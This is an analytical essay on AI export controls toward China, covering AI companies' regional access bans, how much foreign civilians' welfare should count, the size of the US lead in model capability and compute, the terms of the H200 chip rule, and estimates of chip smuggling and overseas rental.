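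OpenAI never listed mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea among the places it serves. Until 2024, though, Chinese developers could often still connect their own apps to its models through its API, which lets one program send requests to another. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would block this traffic from July. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI gave no reason beyond enforcing its policy on unsupported regions. Lu thought that fear of hacking, the copying of OpenAI's models and coming US rules might all have played a part.

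The ban mostly affected people who were building products on OpenAI's models, and their customers. OpenAI published no count of either group. Many had alternatives within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published a guide to switching to its own cloud service in China, which offered the same models to business customers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave 150 million free tokens (the fragments of text in which companies measure AI use) to anyone who switched. In Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), developers said they expected little effect on the industry. Global Times is a state newspaper with a strong incentive to report this, but the free offers suggest that most users found a replacement.

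Anthropic already excluded people and companies in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. A subsidiary abroad could use Anthropic's models to build products that end up helping the Chinese military, or could distil them to improve Chinese models. Anthropic also said such companies might use its models to compete with American and allied technology firms, which is partly a commercial concern.

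Anthropic's ban on China-controlled companies could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic did not say how many people lost access. Because the rule is based on ownership, a Malaysian engineer at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore would lose access, but a Chinese engineer at a French company in Paris would not. Ownership is easier to check than intended use, but the rule treats a Chinese-owned maker of hospital software the same as one that sells to the army.

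Anthropic's reasons for restricting access are stronger for companies than for individuals. A student in Wuhan who wants help with statistics has no trade secrets to hand over and is unlikely to distil a model. But a developer that opened its service to students would have trouble keeping companies out, since one company can pose as many students. Identity checks could help, but they cost money, and some users would not want a foreign company to know who they are.

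The US government had the same problem with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's top models, which led the company to disable them for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so it applied even to a Chinese doctoral student in Boston. Most users had no access from 12 June until 1 July.

Having two barriers also makes responsibility harder to assign. If China would block ChatGPT anyway, OpenAI's ban makes no difference to most Chinese people today, and the Chinese government could make the same argument about its own block. It would be odd if this excused both. A more sensible approach is to judge each barrier by the harm it would do if the other were removed, multiplied by the chance of that happening. For households in China that chance looks small, so the American ban does them little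 expected harm. The American barrier matters more for Chinese laboratories and for most people in Russia.

### How much foreign civilians count

On the cosmopolitan view, a person's welfare matters equally wherever they live. In the best-known argument for this view, Peter Singer wrote in 1972 that someone who could easily save a child drowning in a nearby pond ought to do so, and that distance alone does not make a child in another country matter less. A cosmopolitan official would count an hour that AI saves someone in Shanghai the same as an hour it saves someone in Chicago.

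Most governments, and most voters, think that a state owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Its citizens pay its taxes, obey its laws and have no other government to protect them. Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that even a cosmopolitan can accept much of this, because everyone needs protecting and it makes sense to assign each person to a particular state, much as a hospital assigns patients to doctors. On this view, foreigners still matter to a state that has special duties to its citizens, just as a doctor may not harm another doctor's patients.

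It is possible to test how much this disagreement matters by adding a term to the formula:

U = V + wC − kP

Here w is the weight the exporter puts on a foreign civilian's gain compared with a citizen's. It is 0 for a government that cares only about its own people and 1 for a fully cosmopolitan one. C and P should include only what the export adds to existing substitutes. In the earlier table's invented figures, with k at 0.8, the chip with mostly military benefits had V = 4, C = 4 and P = 6, so its value was −0.8. With the new term it breaks even at w = 0.2, so a government that valued a foreigner's gain at a quarter of a citizen's would approve the sale. The tool for finding software flaws had V = 4, C = 2 and P = 8. Its value is −0.4 even at w = 1, so a fully cosmopolitan government would still refuse to export it. The medical model was already worth exporting without the new term, and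 in general w changes the decision only where the other considerations are fairly evenly balanced.

A cosmopolitan might also apply a stricter test than this formula, because P measures only power that the rival can use against the exporter. Someone who counts everyone equally must also count harm to people in third countries, whom the rival might attack, and to the rival's own citizens, whom its police might watch more closely.

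Some people defend refusing to sell on the grounds that it only withholds a benefit, and that nobody has a right to another country's inventions. This defence is reasonable for a company, which generally has no duty to serve everyone. It works less well for a government that forbids a sale, because the government is stopping a deal that the buyer and seller had both agreed to. Preventing a willing seller from supplying a hospital needs more justification than declining to give the hospital a free computer. A real security risk can provide that justification, as it does for many other goods.

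### The comparison with economic sanctions

Critics sometimes liken AI controls to economic sanctions, which have a long record of hurting civilians. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025 that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 560,000 deaths a year. They compared many countries over several decades, but the effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble. In the 1990s, campaigners blamed UN sanctions on Iraq for half a million child deaths. That figure is the most famous in this debate, but Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that it was wrong because it relied on survey data that Iraq's government had manipulated.

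AI controls currently do less harm than the comparison with broad sanctions suggests. Broad sanctions take away income, food imports and medicines that people already depend on and cannot easily replace. AI controls withhold something new from people who often have a close substitute for free. They are also much narrower, since China can still sell its goods abroad and buy wheat and insulin. No study has linked AI controls to deaths, and such an effect would be hard to detect when the gap in model quality is a matter of months.

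Exemptions from sanctions can fail in practice. US sanctions on Iran formally exempt medicine, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that banks refused to handle payments for it because they feared penalties, and that patients had trouble getting drugs as a result. AI companies have a similar incentive to exclude too many people, since they could be fined for admitting the wrong user but usually lose only a customer by turning away a legitimate one. A licence that exempts civilians will therefore help them only if companies are willing to use it. The comparison between AI and medicine will become fairer if hospitals come to rely on frontier models as they now rely on imported drugs, especially in countries without a good alternative.

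### Benefits that return to the exporter

Some of the benefit of exporting AI returns to the exporting country. If a Chinese laboratory uses an American model to find a cancer drug, American patients can eventually take the drug, and American scientists can build on any results the laboratory publishes. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria cross borders, so people in London benefit if a hospital in Guangzhou learns to stop them sooner. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists' use of AI rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce, and China's is one of the largest in the world.

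A drug discovered in a rival state can save lives far beyond its borders. Chinese scientists found artemisinin in the early 1970s through a secret military project to protect North Vietnamese soldiers from malaria during their war with the United States. It has since become the basis of standard malaria treatment and has saved millions of lives, mostly in Africa. But the World Health Organization did not recommend combinations based on it until 2001. An official who counts future cures as a benefit of exporting AI should discount them for such delays and for results that the rival keeps secret.

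These returns count toward V, the exporter's own gain in the formula. If a fifth of C eventually comes back as treatments and knowledge, V rises by 0.2C, which has the same effect as setting w at 0.2. A government that cared nothing about foreigners would then approve the mostly military chip at break-even. The share that returns is probably much higher for medical research than for office work, and a general-purpose chip can be used for either.

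## What a lead is worth and how much chip sales shorten it

An exporter has to weigh these benefits against the sale's effect on its own lead, a term people use in three ways. A lead in model capability is the time a rival needs to match the leader's best model, usually counted in months. A lead in compute is the ratio between two countries' stocks of AI chips, weighted by computing power. A lead in adoption means that one country's companies, hospitals and ministries use AI more widely and better than another's.

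A country's leads in compute, capability and adoption can differ widely in size. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 while the United States kept a large advantage in compute. Chinese models are still some months behind, but the distinction is useful for export policy because a chip sale changes the compute ratio as soon as the buyer switches the chips on, while its effect on capability and adoption depends on how the buyer uses them.

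### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress. But the error range for Qwen3-Max, 140 to 153, is too wide for a difference of a month or two to mean much.

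The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability grows. It then finds the abilities that best fit the results. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests in advance and some of them are not public.

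The size of the gap depended on the task. V4 came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. Headlines about parity often rest on tests where most good models score near the maximum. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the two countries' best models only 2.7% apart. A gap that small can still represent months of work. On a graduate-level science test, V4 got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%, so V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.

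Cyber skills need separate treatment because intruders can use them at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two Chinese open-weight models, V4 and GLM-5.2, with closed American ones. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

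In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). A week later, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture.

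In one of their tests, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten.

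K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the browser test, so it is less certain than the ratings of other models. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the difference between K3 and an American model is therefore smaller than the scores indicate.

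K3 looks more like steady progress than a sudden leap. Its preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November. Epoch AI puts the gap since January 2026 at four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. A lead of roughly half a year fits most of this evidence. These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models, so a company that keeps a stronger model for its own researchers may be further ahead than its releases show.

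### The leads in compute and adoption

The compute lead is much larger, and estimates of it differ more. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9:1 and 12:1 in April 2026. Wang's figure in November was about 7:1. Both figures cover each country's total compute, including chips bought years ago.

New production is far more lopsided. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43:1 and 111:1. The installed ratio is lower because China still runs chips it imported earlier and American companies sell many of their chips to other countries.

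It is unclear whether the United States or China leads in AI adoption. Microsoft's figures put the United States well ahead, but the Chinese government counts far more Chinese users than Microsoft does. Neither source distinguishes extensive use, such as a factory reorganising its work around AI, from casual use, such as a student asking a chatbot for a recipe.

### What a lead can buy

A company with the best model can charge customers more for it, but only if they need the best. UK AISI found that on tasks both models could do reliably, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The leader's profits therefore come mostly from work that cheaper models cannot do, and this work changes every few months. These profits help maintain the lead. Wang notes that American developers use their higher revenue to hire talented researchers, many of them from China.

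Half a year is short for most military purposes, since armed forces often take many years to buy a system and learn to use it. Cyber operations are the main exception. There the lead also gives banks, hospitals and software companies time to find and repair flaws with the strongest closed model before attackers get an open-weight model of similar skill. On UK AISI's figures, they have four to seven months. A chip sale that moved Chinese developers forward by one month would cut that time by between a seventh and a quarter. Defenders only benefit if they have access to the model and install the repairs.

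A lead can also allow time for safety work. A country seven months ahead could spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be first. But the company doing the testing may have an American competitor only a few weeks behind. The national lead gives that company little extra time unless its competitors slow down too.

The most a lead could bring is lasting dominance, which some people expect if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Suppose capability doubles every six months and the rival is six months behind. The leader is then twice as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead contains six doublings, which makes the leader 64 times as capable. The rival's progress would speed up in the same way six months later, so the leader would have to do something decisive before then, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data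 centres. It would also have to stop the rival from stealing the model. And factories, laboratories and the leader's own armed forces may not be able to keep up with the software.

Compute would matter more in that situation, because a country with ten times the chips could run about ten times as many AI researchers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals American secrets but, because it has less compute, stays three to six months behind through 2028. The scenario shows how a lead of a few months could become very important, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

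### Whether being first matters

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that being first with a new technology has usually decided which country becomes the strongest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise a country's power when they spread through its whole economy, which takes decades. Germany led in much of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States still pulled ahead. Ding attributes this to the many ordinary mechanical engineers it trained, who could put new machines to use in many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American companies adopted computers more widely.

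If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead at the frontier will matter much less than whether American and Chinese hospitals and manufacturers learn to use AI well. But Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install and learn, and an AI agent may be able to do some of that work itself. AI can also help design its successor, which no earlier technology could do. And a spy agency can use a good AI hacking tool before the rest of the economy adopts AI.

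Ding's thesis does not settle whether to sell chips, although people who favour sales sometimes cite it as if it did. Chinese companies would use many of the chips to serve customers, which would speed up adoption in China. If the lead that matters is in adoption, a sale may harm the exporter more than its effect on training suggests.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made the timing of AI progress central to chip policy in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) summarises their argument. They ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence (systems far better than people at nearly all mental work) or level off for a long time, how quickly a follower could copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing at full speed. If superintelligence is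 achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, they would tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as officials can enforce them.

Brookings drew the opposite conclusion for policy because it judged in February that progress had stalled. That judgement now looks wrong. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, released in April, had more than four times the odds of solving a given task that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had in February. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber skill that same month. Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is close, but it removes the main reason Brookings gave for relaxing.

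An official can decide whether to allow a sale without being sure whether superintelligence is near. Suppose losing a month of lead does 100 units of harm if superintelligence is near and 1 if it is not, in the same arbitrary units as before, and a sale that shortens the lead by a month brings 10 units of benefit. With these invented numbers, the sale makes sense only if the official puts the chance that superintelligence is near below about 9%, so even one who puts it at 10% should refuse. A sale can also affect the lead for years. Developers have used past generations of chips to train frontier models for about four years after their release, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 came out in 2024, so a Chinese developer that buys it in 2026 might still be training on it in 2028.

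### The arithmetic of a sale

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. If American companies sell China 5 more units, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 6.7:1. One way to turn this into months is to ask how long the compute behind the largest training runs takes to grow by the same factor. The sale multiplies China's stock by 1.5. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 1.5-fold in x years, where 4^x = 1.5. Therefore:

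months gained = 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(4) ≈ 3.5

Fourfold growth is close to the recent pace. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, or growth of 3.9 times a year. The Grok figure is speculative, and Epoch AI gives no estimate for most newer models, so the pace in 2026 is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Compute should grow somewhat faster than cost, because a dollar buys more compute each year.

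| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | Months gained from a sale that raises China's stock by half |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.0 |
| 3 times | 4.4 |
| 4 times | 3.5 |
| 5 times | 3.0 |

The result also depends on where the chips would have gone otherwise. If factories are at full capacity and American customers would have bought the 5 units, the United States would have had 105 units to the rival's 10 without the sale. The sale then shortens the lead by 3.9 months at fourfold growth, instead of 3.5.

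This method overstates how far behind China is. At a ratio of 10:1 and fourfold growth, it implies a gap of 20 months, but Chinese models are only about seven months behind. Chinese developers have closed much of the difference through efficient methods, chips rented abroad and distillation. If the effect of a chip sale shrank in the same proportion, 3.5 months on paper would become about 1.2 months of model capability. This correction is rough because additional chips may be worth more or less to a developer than the ones it already has.

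A country's stock of chips is a poor predictor of the size of its largest training run. The stock belongs to many companies, which use much of it to answer users' requests and run small experiments. The largest run uses only the chips that a single developer can bring together for a few months, and developers in the same country make very different choices about how much compute to use. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about an eighth as much training compute as Grok 4 and scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used less than 1% as much as Grok 4 and scored only two points lower. The American run is therefore 119 times as large as the Chinese one if the American model is Grok 4, and 16 times as large if it is GPT-5.

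The buyer therefore matters as much as the quantity. Suppose China has 10 units and its largest training run uses 1 of them. If one developer gets all 5 new units and adds them to that run, the run becomes six times as large, which is equivalent to more than 15 months of frontier growth. The run would stay the same size if internet companies used all 5 to answer customers' questions.

Some direct evidence indicates that limited compute holds back at least one leading Chinese developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. Because this is the company's own forecast for a complete cut-off, it suggests a rough upper limit on what controls could achieve against that company.

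### The terms of the H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US government's rule for the H200, sets limits for each type of chip and does not mention the national ratio. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data in and out of memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

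The performance score multiplies the trillions of calculations a chip does each second by the number of bits in each number it uses. An H200 does 1,979 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and its bandwidth is 4,800. A B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, scores at least 36,000 and has a bandwidth of 8,000. The exporter must also meet these conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
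- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- A laboratory based in the United States, with no stake in the deal, must test each shipment there before it leaves. It may test a sample.
- The buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list any in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- The sale must comply with existing bans on military users.

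The laboratory can confirm that the chips perform no better than the exporter declared, but it cannot know what the buyer will train on them. The performance limit is also less restrictive than it seems, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls, estimated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster with H200s at about 50% extra cost. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

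This makes the 50% cap the most important term, but it is tied to the wrong quantity. It depends on how many H200s Americans buy, not on how much compute China has. If H200s made up 20 of America's 100 units, the cap would let China buy 10. China's stock would double from 10 units to 20, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 5:1, shortening the lead by six months by the formula above. AI Frontiers calculated that the rule could allow as many as two million H200s.

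Actual shipments stayed far below that, partly because Beijing restricted them. An H200 does a little over 40% as many 8-bit calculations as a B300, so the 200,000 chips that US officials approved for ByteDance and Tencent would equal more than 80,000 B300s. That is only slightly more than 1% of American production for 2026, but it is within the range of estimates for Huawei's entire output.

### What the production estimates mean

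The best-known estimates of the effect of H200 sales to China come from the Institute for Progress. It calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The second range is wide because nobody knew how many chips Chinese companies would buy, or how American developers would use their own. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and H200s cannot. If American developers stay with 8-bit numbers, the institute puts their country's advantage at between 1.3 and 4.0 times. If they learn to exploit 4-bit numbers fully, it is between 2.1 and 6.7 times. (The 1.2 comes from the institute's summary, which differs slightly from its main text.)

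These figures count one year's production, while the ratio of about 10:1 counts everything installed, so they don't show that China would nearly catch up. Suppose again that the United States starts with 100 units and China with 10, and that the United States adds 100 during the year.

| What China adds in the year | Ratio of new compute | Ratio of all installed compute at year's end |
|---|---|---|
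| 3 units (no exports or smuggling) | 33:1 | 15:1 |
| 25 units (unrestricted sales, lower demand) | 4:1 | 5.7:1 |
| 77 units (unrestricted sales, very high demand) | 1.3:1 | 2.3:1 |

Even at the highest demand, the United States would have more than twice China's compute after a year. But a complete ban would widen the lead from 10:1 to 15:1, as the first row shows, so comparing the results with today's ratio understates how much of the lead sales give up. Unrestricted sales also go further than any policy the government adopted, so the estimates for them are useful as an upper limit on the damage but don't describe 2026 well.

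### Proposals to fix the ratio or match China's chips

Some people want to write the compute ratio into export rules. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants officials to approve chip exports only while America has at least ten times China's total data-centre compute. AI Frontiers proposes holding the ratio at about 8:1 or 9:1 so that companies could sell a moderate number of chips now.

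The number of chips China may buy under such a rule is the American stock divided by the target ratio, minus what China already has. If the United States has 100 units and China has 10, a target of 8:1 allows China to buy 2.5 units, 9:1 allows 1.1 and 10:1 allows none. If the American stock then doubles to 200 while China reaches 13 on its own, the 10:1 target allows 7 units. Companies could therefore sell more chips to China as the United States builds more data centres.

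A small error in the estimate of China's stock would greatly change these quotas. If the true ratio today is 12:1, China has 8.3 units and a 9:1 target allows a sale of 2.8. If the ratio is already 9:1, the same target allows no sales, and if Wang's 7:1 is right, China is already well over every proposed limit. Officials would have trouble telling these cases apart. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Estimates of smuggling are just as uncertain. Someone would also have to decide whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Chinese.

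Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that the agencies have little experience with such commercial questions, and that one wrong estimate would determine a year of orders for chips that last much longer. More frequent estimates would help. Officials could also base the quota on the high end of the estimated range for China's stock, which would protect the lead but lose some sales.

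AI Frontiers proposes limiting the quality of chip exports as well as the quantity, by allowing only chips that perform no better than those China can make in large numbers. The H200 would not be allowed today because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, and Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Counting only chips in wide production would prevent Chinese companies from loosening the limit by making a few advanced prototypes.

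Limiting the quality of exported chips would not be enough without a quota. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the company will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Unlimited sales of chips no better than Huawei's could therefore multiply China's supply many times. The limit would also create a commercial problem for Nvidia, which would have to keep making old designs for one market because its best chips, according to Feith, are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

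A fixed ratio also doesn't limit China's absolute capabilities. If the American stock of compute grows fourfold a year and the ratio stays at 10:1, China's stock grows fourfold too and reaches today's American level in 20 months. This is acceptable if the danger is that China catches up, but much less reassuring if the danger is a particular ability, such as breaking into hospital networks, that takes a certain amount of compute regardless of how much the United States has.

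## Whether access can be denied

A quota or ban protects a lead only if it changes what the rival obtains. Some critics of export controls say it rarely does. Smugglers can carry chips across borders, Chinese companies can rent them abroad, and developers can learn from American models or download free ones. On this view, the exporter loses a sale and the refusal hardly affects the rival. The claim is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

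### Smuggled chips

In a typical scheme, a company in South-East Asia orders servers, which often hold eight AI chips each, and says it will use them in its own data centre. It then hands them to brokers who send them to China. Vendors there advertise openly, since selling the chips breaks no Chinese law. In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. They say most of the servers went on to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million, for April and May 2025.

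Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a newer B200 counts as more than two H100s. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diversion, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid vendors. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

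Both methods depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion has been detected, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If smugglers actually moved 240,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents, the total would be 300,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.4 million at a rate of 10%.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or Nvidia's count may have been incomplete. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its owners may have ties to China, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show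 where the chips are.

Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered less time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

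| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three ranges overlap, but they support each other less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor method from CNAS.

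### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

In *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman gave a higher figure, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the electricity the chips need. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. If the chips were all B300s, at about 2 kilowatts each, there would be 750,000, with the computing power of roughly 1.8 million H100s.

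This estimate is near the top of Epoch AI's range or above it, but it covers most of an additional year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. If they kept up that pace, the total would pass 1.1 million by the end of 2026, so the two estimates may not be far apart.

The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where it was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The server imports that China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan reports to China.

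SemiAnalysis divided the value of the shipments by the number of units to find out which of these servers hold AI chips. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The firm estimates the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

These records are good evidence that expensive servers reach China indirectly, but they can't show how many of the shipments were illegal. Customs records from different countries rarely match, and this category also includes ordinary servers. Some of the AI chips may have been licensed, and licensed H200s also take an indirect route because they must first go through an American testing laboratory. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China, and legal and illegal trade would be easiest to confuse on that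 route.

The $11 billion would also account for much less than 1.5 gigawatts. It would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With eight chips per server and 2 kilowatts per chip, they would use about 0.44 gigawatts. The rest has to come from earlier years, other routes and private sources that outsiders cannot check. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, so a striking number helps it attract subscribers, although they would notice if its numbers were often wrong.

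A narrower comparison, in Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, gives a smaller figure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Malaysian-made servers that passed through Singapore could explain some of the gap. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell use in Chinese AI models, but the developers could have trained those models on rented chips.

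### What would stop smuggling

In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia seized servers the shipper had declared as electric components. At SemiAnalysis's prices, the shipment contained about 30 servers, or roughly 0.1% of the trade the firm considers suspicious.

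CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify chip distributors, require them to use approved shipping companies and track each shipment with a digital waybill. These measures would make it harder to falsify documents or reroute a crate at a port. They would do less to stop a buyer who installs the servers, passes an inspection and moves them a month later. Chips that report their own location could help with that.

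### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to BIS's 2009 conclusion, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Owning the chips did require a licence, and according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), this has also applied to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. The company therefore could not put restricted chips in its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them in a data centre that someone else owned.

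Some tenants brought their data with them. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

The amount of renting is even less certain than the amount of smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's central figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. If smuggled and rented chips together came to slightly less than that, subtracting the smuggled chips would leave about 600,000 H100 equivalents rented by Chinese companies. This figure is rough because it combines estimates made months apart.

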